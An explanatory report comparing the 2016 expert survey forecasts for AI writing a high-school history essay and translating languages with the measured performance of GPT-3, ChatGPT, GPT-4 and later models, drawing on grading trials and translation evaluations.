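# How the 2016 expert forecasts for AI essay writing and translation compare with GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4

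## What the 2016 survey asked and what the experts answered

For the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and its collaborators ask machine learning researchers when AI will be able to do various things. They ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2016 edition had one question about writing a high-school history essay and three about translation. People have since used language models for both, so the forecasts can be compared with what happened.

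Forty-two researchers answered the essay question, and their answers can be used to give three different dates by which experts saw an even chance of success, which complicates the comparison. The median was 2023 among those asked to name a number of years. The 2036 date comes from those asked to give probabilities for fixed years. The published paper combines the two groups and arrives at 2026.

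### The respondents and the models

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They invited 1,634 researchers who had papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues for machine learning research, and 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong views about AI's future would be no more likely than others to reply. Respondents were a little more junior than non-respondents, averaging 8.6 years in the field against 11.1, and had fewer citations. Grace and colleagues call these differences small. They also found that neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI. This is some reassurance that the differences did not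 skew the results, but they did not report the same check for essays or translation.

The survey covered 32 "milestones", narrow tasks that AI might one day perform, and each respondent saw four chosen at random. That kept the questionnaire to about twelve minutes, but it meant that a milestone typically drew only around 40 answers. Roughly half of those respondents got each of the two forms of the question, so the 2023 and 2036 dates for the essay each come from about twenty people.

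None of the experts had seen anything like the systems in this comparison. A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and it then produces new text one predicted word at a time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and it could attempt a new task from a written instruction or a handful of examples, without retraining. OpenAI used human feedback to tune ChatGPT to follow instructions in conversation, and released it on 30 November 2022. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared about 4.0, 6.5 and 6.8 years after the survey.

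### The wording of the four milestones

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains the text that respondents saw. The essay milestone is to write a high-school history essay that would "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". The example is an answer to the question "How did the whaling industry affect the industrial revolution?"

A plagiarism detector looks for text copied from existing sources. The milestone does not mention AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a model wrote a text, copied or not. It also does not specify a grade or a length. Nor does it set a success rate, although the mathematics milestone on the same list requires a system to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously". On a literal reading, one good history essay would be enough to meet the essay milestone. Respondents probably pictured a more dependable system, but nobody asked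 them how they interpreted the milestone.

The three translation milestones differ a great deal in difficulty:

- **Ordinary translation.** The system must translate about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but has no skill as a translator. It must do so for most types of text and most popular languages, including hard ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic.
- **Speech from subtitles.** The system must translate speech in a new language after learning that language only from subtitled films, in unlimited supply. It may also use the usual training data for other languages. The milestone includes no human standard at all, and it is not quite clear whether the films' dialogue, or just their subtitles, would be in the new language.
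- **A newly discovered language.** The system must translate a text into English as well as a team of human experts, with a single document in both languages to work from, as scholars once had with the Rosetta Stone. The language is a difficult one, but every word in the text also appears in the document.

Only the last of these compares AI with experts. Yet Grace and colleagues wrote in their abstract that researchers expected AI to "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. The caption of their timeline describes every milestone as matching or surpassing "human expert/professional performance". The caption is wrong for ordinary translation, where the standard was parity with an untrained bilingual, and their own table labels the task "vs. amateur human". It is also wrong for the essay, where the standard was a good mark at school. Testing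 the abstract's 2024 date against professional translators therefore holds the forecast to a harder standard than the one respondents were given.

### What counts as feasible

The experts forecast when each task would become feasible. The survey defined a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. A task can therefore be feasible before there is a product on sale or even a working system.

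This matters for the comparison because models are released months after they finish training. ChatGPT is a tuned version of a model that finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI could therefore have completed GPT-4 in under a year from September 2021. So any task GPT-4 can do was feasible by about September 2021, a year and a half before the model's release. By the same reasoning, any task ChatGPT can do was feasible by early 2021, more than a year and a half before its launch.

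OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's capabilities seem to come mainly from its initial training on text, while the later tuning steers the model and spares users the trouble of careful prompting. A well-resourced lab could have done that prompting itself, so feasibility need not be dated from the tuning, even if tuning is what makes these systems useful. A finished model also sets only the latest possible date for feasibility. If a lab could have built the same model sooner but didn't, the survey's definition would count the earlier date.

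### The answers

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities question). The others estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years question). (The paper's appendix gives the middle year as 25, but the questionnaire had 20.) The table shows the answers to both questions, as published in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), beside the aggregate forecasts of Grace and colleagues.

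| Milestone | Respondents | Aggregate forecast: years until a 50% chance | Fixed-probabilities medians: years until a 10%, 50%, 90% chance | Fixed-years medians: chance within 10, 20, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 42 | 9.6 | 2, 7, 15 | 25%, 50%, 90% |
| Ordinary translation | 42 | 8 | 3, 7, 15 | 50%, 65%, 94.5% |
| Speech from subtitles | 38 | 10 | 5, 10, 15 | 30%, 50%, 90% |
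| Newly discovered language | 35 | 16.6 | 10, 20, 50 | 20%, 50%, 95% |

Both questions ask for points on the same curve of probability over time, but people answer them differently. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reported that respondents consistently gave later forecasts when they had to supply probabilities. The median respondent answered 40 years when asked when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 30% when asked for the chance of this within 40 years.

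The choice of median matters a lot for the essay, which has an even chance after 7 years on one question and after 20 on the other. It matters much less for ordinary translation, where the date is 2023 from the fixed-probabilities question, 2024 from the aggregate and 2026 from the fixed-years question.

The form of the question affected the answers across the whole list. In *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?*, Grace (2017) counted either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks as ones the median respondent thought likely within ten years, depending on the form. The figure from the aggregate forecasts was 20. Grace took this sensitivity to wording as a sign that the guesses are "not super reliable", though better than nothing. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier forecasting research on which form is more accurate, so they averaged over both.

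### From three answers to one curve

The averaging takes two steps. Each respondent supplied three points, each a year paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to those points, using the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ (in years), and the probability that the event has happened by year t is

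F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total come to 1. When k is a whole number there is a simple way to picture this: the event needs k steps, one after another, and each takes θ years on average. The fitting picks the k and θ that make the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three points as small as possible. With two numbers to adjust and three points to hit, the fit is usually close but not exact. The curve also has to approach 100% eventually, so the method leaves no room for a respondent who thinks a task may never be feasible.

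The second step is to average the heights of everyone's curves, year by year. The result is the aggregate forecast, and the date in the paper is the year in which it crosses 50%. Grace and colleagues label these dates "median", which could be misread as the middle respondent's answer. Grace explained that the word refers to the 50% point of the averaged curve.

For the newly discovered language, the median respondent reached an even chance after 20 years on both forms of the question, but the aggregate forecast crosses 50% after 16.6 years. The dates can differ because the aggregate is an average, so a few very confident respondents can pull its date forward without changing the median. If five people put the chance by some year at 95%, 90%, 40%, 15% and 10%, the median is 40% but the average is already 50%. A similar effect probably explains the earlier aggregate date here.

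AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* handles both steps differently. It replaces the gamma curve with flexible curves that pass exactly through each person's points, and it combines people's forecasts using the median. Its author also considers the average reasonable and is quite uncertain which is best.

A worked example for the essay shows how much hangs on the form of the question. It is an illustration built from the medians in the table and not the survey's own fit, which used each person's answers. Take the fixed-probabilities medians first, 10%, 50% and 90% at 2, 7 and 15 years. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 4 lies close to them, and for that shape the formula shortens to

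F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/4)(1 + t/4).

At 2, 7 and 15 years it gives 9%, 52% and 89%. Putting in the release dates of the three models gives the chance, on this curve, that the essay would be feasible by then:

- GPT-3, t = 4.0: 1 − e^(−1) × 2 ≈ 26%
- ChatGPT, t = 6.5: 1 − e^(−1.625) × 2.625 ≈ 48%
- GPT-4, t = 6.8: 1 − e^(−1.7) × 2.7 ≈ 51%

A much flatter curve fits the median answers to the fixed-years question. A gamma distribution with shape 1.5 and scale 17 years gives probabilities of 24%, 50% and 88% at 10, 20 and 50 years, close to the respondents' medians of 25%, 50% and 90%. On that curve, the chance that AI could do the task is about 7% by the release of GPT-3, 14% by the release of ChatGPT and 15% by the release of GPT-4.

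Averaging the two curves with equal weight, to imitate the survey's method, gives 17%, 31% and 33% for the three releases. The averaged curve crosses 50% after about 10.6 years, a year later than the published 9.6. That is reasonably close for a rough estimate that uses medians instead of individual answers.

If ChatGPT could write the essay, one group of respondents had given the task a 48% chance of being feasible by the time of ChatGPT's release, and the other group had given it 14%. But the survey counted a task as feasible once a leading lab was within a year of being able to do it, which moves the date for the underlying model back to early 2021. The two groups' forecasts for that date were about a third and a little under 10%. On that reading, even the more optimistic group expected the essay somewhat too late.

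## Could GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 write the essay?

GPT-4 could write the essay on most readings of the milestone. GPT-3 fell a little short, and ChatGPT is a borderline case. Nearly all the doubt is about whether the essays would get high enough grades, because new text from a model usually passes plagiarism detectors. The ideal test would have history teachers mark a large batch of school essays, some by students and some by models, without knowing which were which. None of the trials below quite does that, because some used history teachers but only a few essays, and the larger ones covered other subjects or older students.

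### GPT-3

Brown and colleagues tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones, though they did not ask anyone to grade its essays. They gave the model three earlier articles as examples, then the headline and subtitle of a real story, and it wrote an article of about 200 words. Around 80 Americans judged 25 stories, some real and some generated, and got 52% right, where guessing would get 50%. People got 86% right when the generated stories came from a deliberately bad model. Brown and colleagues then tried 12 stories of about 500 words, closer in length to a short school essay, and people again got 52% right for GPT-3.

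So GPT-3 could write fluent prose of roughly the right length. This is weak evidence of the grade its essay would get, because a news article doesn't need an argument and the participants weren't checking facts. Brown and colleagues noted that factual errors could reveal that GPT-3 had written an article, and a history teacher would take marks off for such errors.

EduRef, an education website, came closer to the milestone in early 2021. It hired professors to set assignments in US history, law, research methods and creative writing, according to The Next Web's *Who writes better essays* (2021). GPT-3 and a few undergraduates and recent graduates did the assignments, and the professors marked the papers without names on them. GPT-3's short story failed, but its history essay, on American exceptionalism, got a B-minus, while the human history papers got a B and a C-plus.

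The B-minus slightly overstates GPT-3's ability. EduRef's project manager generated two history papers and kept the one that read more like an essay. The other draft in such a pair usually just restated the question. EduRef also trimmed the text for length and repetition. However, the professors were presumably marking to a college standard, and a school might have graded the essay more generously. Still, a B-minus is not a high grade, and this was a single essay.

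### ChatGPT

Two high-school teachers were not very impressed with history essays ChatGPT wrote in its first months. In the discussion under Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), a commenter described giving ChatGPT the survey's whaling question and asking for the best 1,200-word essay that the top student in a history class could write. The commenter's friend, who teaches high-school history, gave the result "a good '5' out of 9", which is a strong pass for British pupils aged 14 to 16. The post's author mentioned another high-school teacher, who had judged two ChatGPT history essays below average, at 9 out of 20 or lower.

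A third teacher, James Tate, was a bit more positive. He marked ChatGPT's answer to a past question from the Advanced Placement (AP) US history exam for *How Smart is ChatGPT?* (2023), a test by the school newspaper Harker Aquila. AP exams cover college-level courses that American students take in high school. Tate passed the answer, finding plenty of correct content in a slightly odd order.

None of the four pieces of writing got a high grade, but the grades are only rough evidence because one marker's opinion of one essay is a very noisy measurement. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five experts independently marked the same physics essays, some written by people and some by models. The average correlation between two markers' rankings was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. If history teachers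 are even roughly as inconsistent, another teacher could easily have given the whaling essay a 7 or a 3.

Larger trials put ChatGPT somewhat higher. For Education Next's *To Teach Better Writing, Don’t Ban Artificial Intelligence. Instead, Embrace it*, Michael Horn and Daniel Curtis gave ChatGPT 27 essay tasks from a real school curriculum, three for each grade from 4 to 12. A commercial grading service marked the unedited essays against Tennessee's official criteria. Every type of essay passed at every grade level, and in the upper grades ChatGPT was "a solid B or C student". But these were English assignments, and ChatGPT did worst on those about long works of literature, which received all five of its D+ marks. History questions don't usually depend on a close reading of one novel or play, so the literature tasks may understate what it could do in a history class.

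The biggest study is by Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023), in *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*. They took 90 topics from an online forum where high-school students post essays for feedback, and compared the student's essay on each topic with two by ChatGPT, one using GPT-3.5 (the model it launched with) and one using GPT-4. The prompt was a single plain sentence. A total of 111 German secondary-school teachers each scored up to six essays on seven criteria, from 0 to 6, without being told who or what had written them. The table gives the average scores on some of the criteria and overall.

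| Criterion | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and completeness | 3.58 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
| Logic and composition | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
| Language mastery | 3.90 | 5.03 | 5.25 |
| All seven criteria | 3.69 | 4.36 | 4.68 |

Both models beat the students on every criterion, by the widest margin on language. But beating the average student is easier than getting a high grade. The students' scores had a standard deviation of 1.26, so if they followed a bell curve, GPT-3.5's average would fall at about the 70th percentile of student scores and GPT-4's at about the 78th.

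The comparison is also rather favourable to the models. The students were not native English speakers, although they had chosen a forum where native speakers would help them. The topics were matters of opinion, such as whether schools should teach children to cooperate or to compete, and Herbold and colleagues point out that factual accuracy hardly matters in such essays. It does matter in a history essay, such as one on whaling, which has to state correctly what whale oil was used for and when other fuels replaced it.

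### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has results for two AP history exams, which are about as close as formal exams get to the milestone's subject and age group. On the AP's 1-to-5 scale, GPT-4 got a 5 in US history and a 4 in world history, while GPT-3.5 got a 4 in both. Without image input, GPT-4 also got a 4 in US history, so its advantage may have had more to do with reading the exam's pictures than with writing its essays.

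The scores are for whole exams, which combine multiple-choice questions with written answers, and OpenAI did not publish the marks for the writing. Herbold and colleagues also complain that OpenAI used only one or two outside markers, reported nothing about how well they agreed, and gave the model a good human essay as an example before it wrote its own. In OpenAI's results, both models scored just 2 on each of the two AP English exams, so a good history score doesn't guarantee good essays.

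Grades from university instructors are better evidence about the writing itself. In the summer of 2023, a Harvard student had seven instructors grade GPT-4's answers to assignments from their own first-year courses, and described the results in Slow Boring's *ChatGPT goes to Harvard*. The grades were A, A, A, A-minus, B, B-minus and a pass. One of the As was for a paper of six to eight pages on a modern president's greatest successes and failures, which is effectively a history essay above high-school level. The professor who gave the B-minus, for a paper on presidential crises in Latin America, complained that it ignored economic factors and the main opposing arguments. The student had told the instructors that each essay might be by a person or an AI, and had asked them to ignore the missing citations. Harvard is also known for generous grading, but it's still hard to believe that the paper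 on the president would have done badly in a high-school class.

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues ran the most realistic trial, reported in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024). In the summer of 2023, they submitted GPT-4's answers in five take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading, under the names of 33 invented students. The staff marking the exams did not know about the study. Of the 63 submissions, 46 were sets of short answers and 17 were essays with a 1,500-word limit. Scarfe and colleagues edited the text only to remove stray reference lists and add basic formatting.

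Markers who didn't know they were grading GPT-4's work gave it grades that were on average about half a degree class, or five percentage points, above the real students'. Only 16% of student submissions got a higher grade than the median GPT-4 submission on the same exam. The essay results varied by year of study. The second-year exam had 14 GPT-4 essays and 250 student essays, and the GPT-4 median was almost certain to be higher than the median of 14 student essays picked at random. The final-year exam had only three GPT-4 essays, which did worse than most of the students' work. A high-school essay is surely closer to the second-year standard than to the final-year one, if not below both. Some of the real students may also have used AI, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

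### Newer models

In 2026, LifePrompt, an AI company in Tokyo, gave the University of Tokyo's spring 2026 entrance exams to ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, a much later model than GPT-4. The model had no internet access, according to Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exam After Failing Two Years Ago*, and teachers from a large cram school marked its written answers. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that the model scored 452 out of 550 on the humanities exam, compared with 434 for the best successful applicant. But it scored only about 25% on the history essay questions, according to Tokyo Weekender.

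A mark of 25% is hard to interpret without knowing how applicants did on the same questions, and an exam for one of Japan's most selective universities is much harder than a homework question about whaling. Still, a model that outscored every successful applicant overall did badly on the kind of writing the milestone is about, which is a reason to be cautious about claiming that AI can now write any history essay well.

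Grades from ordinary college courses suggest that instructors give high marks to work done with AI. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley, who studied grades at a Texas research university from 2018 to 2025, told Axios that "we have a C student who is now an A student" (*The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework*, 2026). This evidence is weaker than a blind trial because grade records don't show how much of the work a model did, but it comes from far more coursework than any of the trials above.

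### Plagiarism detectors and AI-text detectors

Plagiarism detectors report how much of an essay matches existing documents. GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually have several plausible next words to choose from, so their essays seldom share long passages with any one document. Two students who give ChatGPT the same question tend to get different essays, and Education Next notes that neither will be anywhere public for a detector to find. Language models occasionally reproduce well-known passages from their training text, so a match is possible. Even so, GPT-3 could probably have met this half of the milestone in 2020.

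In the Reading study, the software for the essay exams gave markers a similarity score for each submission, and they flagged none of the 17 GPT-4 essays. They flagged four of the other 46 submissions, all from the short-answer exams, where the software had no similarity check.

The 2016 wording doesn't make clear whether AI-text detectors count as plagiarism detectors. The best argument for including them is that schools check for plagiarism to find out whether students did their own work, and AI-text detectors serve the same purpose. Turnitin, whose software many schools and universities use to collect and grade assignments, now sells one. But respondents in 2016 were asked about plagiarism detectors, and few of them can have been thinking of software that schools did not yet use. The condition was probably meant to rule out a system that finds a good essay online and hands it in. If so,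 a newly written essay meets the condition, whoever or whatever wrote it. This reading seems more natural, and it is fairer to the forecasters.

If AI-text detectors do count, the answer depends on the detector. Scarfe and colleagues collected some early figures. OpenAI's own detector recognised only 26% of AI-written text, and the company withdrew it. Turnitin at first claimed to catch 97% of text by ChatGPT and GPT-3 while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 in 100 human texts. It later said that results differed in real use, with more false alarms when the software judged less than a fifth of a document to be AI-written. Scarfe and colleagues also cite evidence that detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers more often than native ones. A more recent guide for teachers, *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls the tools "actually quite effective" on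 ChatGPT's unedited output, so an essay straight from a model may well fail such a check today.

Teachers can sometimes recognize AI-written essays without software. UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* describes a high-school experiment in which teachers saw pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT, and picked out ChatGPT's about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five raters judged application essays from 2023 and 2024, half of them AI-written, and most of the raters could tell the two kinds apart to some extent. A suspicious teacher might refuse to give an essay a high grade, or any grade, but that would be a judgement about cheating, not the quality of the history.

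### Invented sources and shallow arguments

Language models sometimes make up facts, and early versions of ChatGPT were notorious for citing books and articles that don't exist. Some would say that an essay with invented facts or sources doesn't deserve a high grade, even if a busy teacher gave it one. Hodges (2025) writes in *The History Teacher* that take-home essays in the humanities are meant to teach students to make clear, specific arguments based on evidence. An essay that relies on invented evidence doesn't make that kind of argument.

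This is a good reason to discount some of the results. The Harvard instructors had agreed to overlook citations, and the German teachers were mostly marking opinions. It is a weaker reason to discount the Reading study, whose prompts asked GPT-4 to refer to academic literature. Some markers there reported references that seemed not to exist, but GPT-4's grades were still high. The milestone doesn't require references, and many high-school essays have none. Factual errors in the text are a bigger worry at that level, and GPT-4 made fewer of them than GPT-3.5, scoring 19 percentage points higher in OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy.

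Invented references have since become less common, partly because models can now search the web. *Can I Do Better Than AI* (2026) describes a medical literature review of more than 3,000 words that researchers had ChatGPT-4o write. All 42 of the review's references were real and correct, but the researchers thought parts of it lacked depth.

Shallowness is less of a problem for the comparison, because graders can see it. The professor who gave the Latin America paper a B-minus took its weak argument into account, and other graders marked ChatGPT down for undeveloped ideas. If an essay still gets an A, its argument was good enough for that class.

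### When AI met the milestone

On a lenient reading, the milestone requires one original history essay that a teacher would give a high grade, and AI met it by 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The A for the paper on a president is the most direct evidence, and the Reading results make it unlikely that this was a fluke. Someone who considers a B a high grade could argue for ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 instead, although the low marks from history teachers are evidence against that date.

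A strict reading would require high grades on nearly every question, accurate facts and sources, and a pass from AI-text detectors. The evidence up to December 2026 doesn't show that AI has met that standard, given how detectors do on unedited text and how ChatGPT did on the Tokyo history questions. AI probably met the rest of the standard by early 2025 if the detector requirement is dropped and the questions are limited to ordinary high-school ones. That date is a guess based largely on university work in other subjects and on the decline of invented references.

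The survey's one-year rule for feasibility moves all these dates back. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so the lenient date becomes August or September 2021. That date may be too early for essays. OpenAI's view that GPT-4's exam ability comes from the initial training is based on comparing the model before and after tuning on multiple-choice questions only. Essays may depend more on the tuning, and OpenAI kept improving the model after August 2022. Counting back a year from the release instead gives March 2022. Either way, the essay was feasible at least a year before 2023, the earliest of the survey's three dates, and about four years before the published 2026. On the strict reading without AI-text detectors, the same rule gives early 2024, between those two forecasts.

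## Could the models translate as well as a bilingual person?

GPT-4 could probably translate as well as an untrained bilingual person, which was the survey's standard for ordinary translation. GPT-3 couldn't, and ChatGPT was good enough only in some languages. Specialised translation systems had probably met this standard for some news articles by 2018, before any of the three models existed.

The milestone is hard to judge mainly because researchers hardly ever compare machines with untrained bilinguals. They usually compare them with professionals, and a machine can translate worse than a professional and still meet the milestone. But the milestone also covers most types of text and most popular languages, while many of the best-known experiments used only news articles in one language pair.

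### How researchers score translations

Researchers usually test machines on texts that a professional has already translated. They call the professional's version the reference, and a computer can score a machine's output by how closely it resembles it. The best-known score of this kind is BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that the two translations share. In its standard form,

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

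where p₁ is the share of single words in the machine's translation that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word runs, and so on up to four. B is a penalty for translations that are too short. It equals 1 if the machine's translation is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1−r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the machine's version.

BLEU gives low scores to good translations that use different words from the reference. If the reference is "the doctor arrived late" and the machine writes "the physician came late", half the words match but none of the two-word runs do, so the sentence on its own scores zero. Researchers reduce this problem by pooling the counts over a whole test set, but the bias remains. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) calls comparison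 with references "nearly useless" for judging translations of near-human quality. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that tuning an English-to-French system for BLEU raised its score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average rating from human judges went from 4.46 to 4.44 out of 6.

Human ratings are slower and more expensive, but they measure something closer to what the survey asked about. Judges usually rate adequacy (how much of the meaning survives), fluency (how natural the result sounds), or both. Their ratings depend on who they are and how much of the text they see, and much of the argument over "human parity" has been about those two choices. A claim of parity means only that judges in a particular test didn't rate the machine's translations significantly worse than the human ones.

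### Specialised systems before GPT-3

One early test used a standard close to the survey's. In September 2016, three months after the survey closed, Google published results for a new translation system based on a neural network. Bilingual raters scored translations by the new system, Google's older system and "humans fluent in both languages" from 0 for nonsense to 6 for a perfect translation. They rated 500 sentences in each direction.

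| Direction | Older system | Neural system | Bilingual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

The neural system scored below human translators in all six translation directions. The gap was 0.2 points or less for Spanish and French, but nearly 0.4 for Chinese. Raters also saw only isolated, fairly easy sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, and Google left longer and harder texts for later work. So in 2016 the system was still some way from the milestone overall, but close to it for the European languages.

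Eighteen months later, Microsoft announced that it had reached parity with professionals in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual crowd workers rated, from 0 to 100, how accurately each translated sentence conveyed the meaning of the original. Hassan and colleagues' best system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation they had commissioned averaged 68.5, a statistical tie. Google's and Microsoft's public translation services scored 54.1 and 56.0 in the same test. Hassan and colleagues did not claim that the result would carry over to other languages or kinds of text.

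Two groups soon re-examined Microsoft's translations. In one of these studies, *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions. When they judged how well single sentences conveyed the original meaning, they chose the machine version 50% of the time and had no significant preference for either. When they judged whole articles, the figure fell to 37%, and the preference for the human version was significant. The machine translated each sentence separately, so it made mistakes that only a reader of the full article would notice. In one six-sentence article about an app, the human translator consistently called it "WeChat Move the Car", but the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

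Another problem, reported in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018), was that half of the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. The human translation was significantly better on sentences originally written in Chinese, while the machine was slightly but not significantly ahead on those originally written in English.

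Toral and colleagues also compared the judgements of two professional translators with those of three bilinguals who had no translation qualifications. The professionals saw a gap of about 1.05 points between the human and machine versions, on a scale derived from their rankings. The unqualified bilinguals saw a gap of 0.38, which was not significant. They agreed with one another less than the professionals did, so their judgements may have been noisier. Toral and colleagues think non-experts are also more forgiving of machine errors.

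These replies make a strong case that Microsoft's system was not as good as a professional translator. They matter less for the milestone, because an untrained bilingual would probably translate worse than a professional too. Hassan and colleagues said that their system significantly beat non-professional crowd workers, but also that many of those workers seemed to have "only a rudimentary grasp" of one of the languages. The survey's comparison is also with a non-professional, but one who is fluent in both languages.

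The best early evidence comes from Czech, one of the survey's hard languages. In *Transforming machine translation*, Popel, Tomkova and colleagues (2020) describe CUBBITT, a system that won a 2018 contest for translating news between English and Czech. They compared its Czech translations with a professional agency's, and this time the judges saw each sentence in the context of its article. The table shows how often judges scored the machine's sentence better or worse than the agency's. The rest were ties.

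| | Non-professional judges: better / worse | Professional translators: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 52% / 26% | 49% / 33% |
| Fluency | 26% / 48% | 23% / 64% |
| Overall quality | 41% / 38% | 32% / 56% |

Both groups thought the machine preserved meaning better and the agency wrote better Czech. The professionals cared more about fluency, so they preferred the agency overall, while the other judges had no significant preference. Since ordinary bilinguals rated the system about equal to a professional agency, it is very likely at least as good as an ordinary bilingual.

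A specialised system probably met the standard for English-to-Czech news in 2018, and Microsoft's may have done so for Chinese-to-English news. It is much less clear whether anyone could have met the whole milestone then. Hassan and colleagues noted that quality varied a great deal between languages and types of text, depending mostly on the amount of training data. Even within news, Popel and colleagues found signs that CUBBITT did worse on entertainment and sport than on business and politics. None of these experiments tested Arabic, another of the survey's hard languages.

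### GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4

GPT-3 was not built to translate, and about 93% of the words in its training text were English. It picked up other languages from the rest. Brown and colleagues showed it some example translations and then gave it new sentences to translate. It did much better translating into English than out of it. From Romanian to English it got a BLEU score of 39.5, compared with 39.9 for the best specialised system they knew of, but from English to Romanian it got 21.0 against 38.5. French and German showed the same pattern. BLEU is a poor guide to small differences in quality, but word choice alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 17 points. The milestone calls for most popular languages, presumably in both directions, so GPT-3 did not meet it.

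ChatGPT was better, but its quality still varied by language. Wenxiang Jiao and colleagues at Tencent tested it soon after its release, in *Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?* It was competitive with commercial services such as Google Translate for major European languages, but well behind for languages that had less training text or were very different from English. In March 2023 they repeated the test with GPT-4, which was comparable to the commercial services even for languages distant from English. Amr Hendy and colleagues at Microsoft ran a larger evaluation in early 2023, *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?*, which tested ChatGPT and other GPT models, but not GPT-4, in 18 translation directions. The models were very competitive in languages with plenty of training text and limited in the others.

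Matching a commercial service doesn't prove that a model translates as well as a bilingual person, so a comparison with people is more informative. In Popel and colleagues' tests, CUBBITT beat the Google Translate of the time by 2.4 points out of 10 on adequacy and 2.1 on fluency, so the commercial services may not have been very good then, though they had improved by 2023.

*GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024), by Jianhao Yan and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with junior, medium and senior human translators on the same texts. The researchers told the human translators not to use machine translation, and gave GPT-4 a simple instruction to translate, like one an ordinary user might write. GPT-4 made about as many errors as the junior translators and more than the medium and senior ones. Its translations were often too literal, while the human translators sometimes read too much into the background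 of a text.

A junior translator is a more demanding comparison than the survey's bilingual. The follow-up study, *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024), gives the example of a graduate student majoring in the target language with a year or two in the translation industry. If GPT-4 was about as good as a junior translator, it was probably better than a fluent speaker with no training or experience, though neither study included untrained bilinguals. The follow-up study covered Chinese, English, Russian and Hindi, but not Czech or Arabic. It had no junior translators between Chinese and Hindi, because translators for that pair were scarce.

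Yan and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, eight months after the first release. The first version may have been slightly worse, but Jiao and colleagues' results suggest that it already had most of the improvement over ChatGPT.

### Newer systems

The annual contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has become the field's main test. Its 2025 edition dealt with most of the objections to the early parity claims. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used only texts originally written in the source language, showed them as whole documents, and hired professional annotators to mark the errors. They also chose harder texts where they had enough to choose from. The texts included news, social media posts, speech, fiction, dialogue and educational material, and the target languages included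 Czech, Chinese and Egyptian Arabic.

Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that people judged. In the other 9, annotators rated at least one machine significantly better than the human translator. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. Outperforming the human translator is a much higher standard than the milestone's, though it depends on how good the human translations were. Hassan and colleagues had warned years earlier that reference translations can be remarkably poor.

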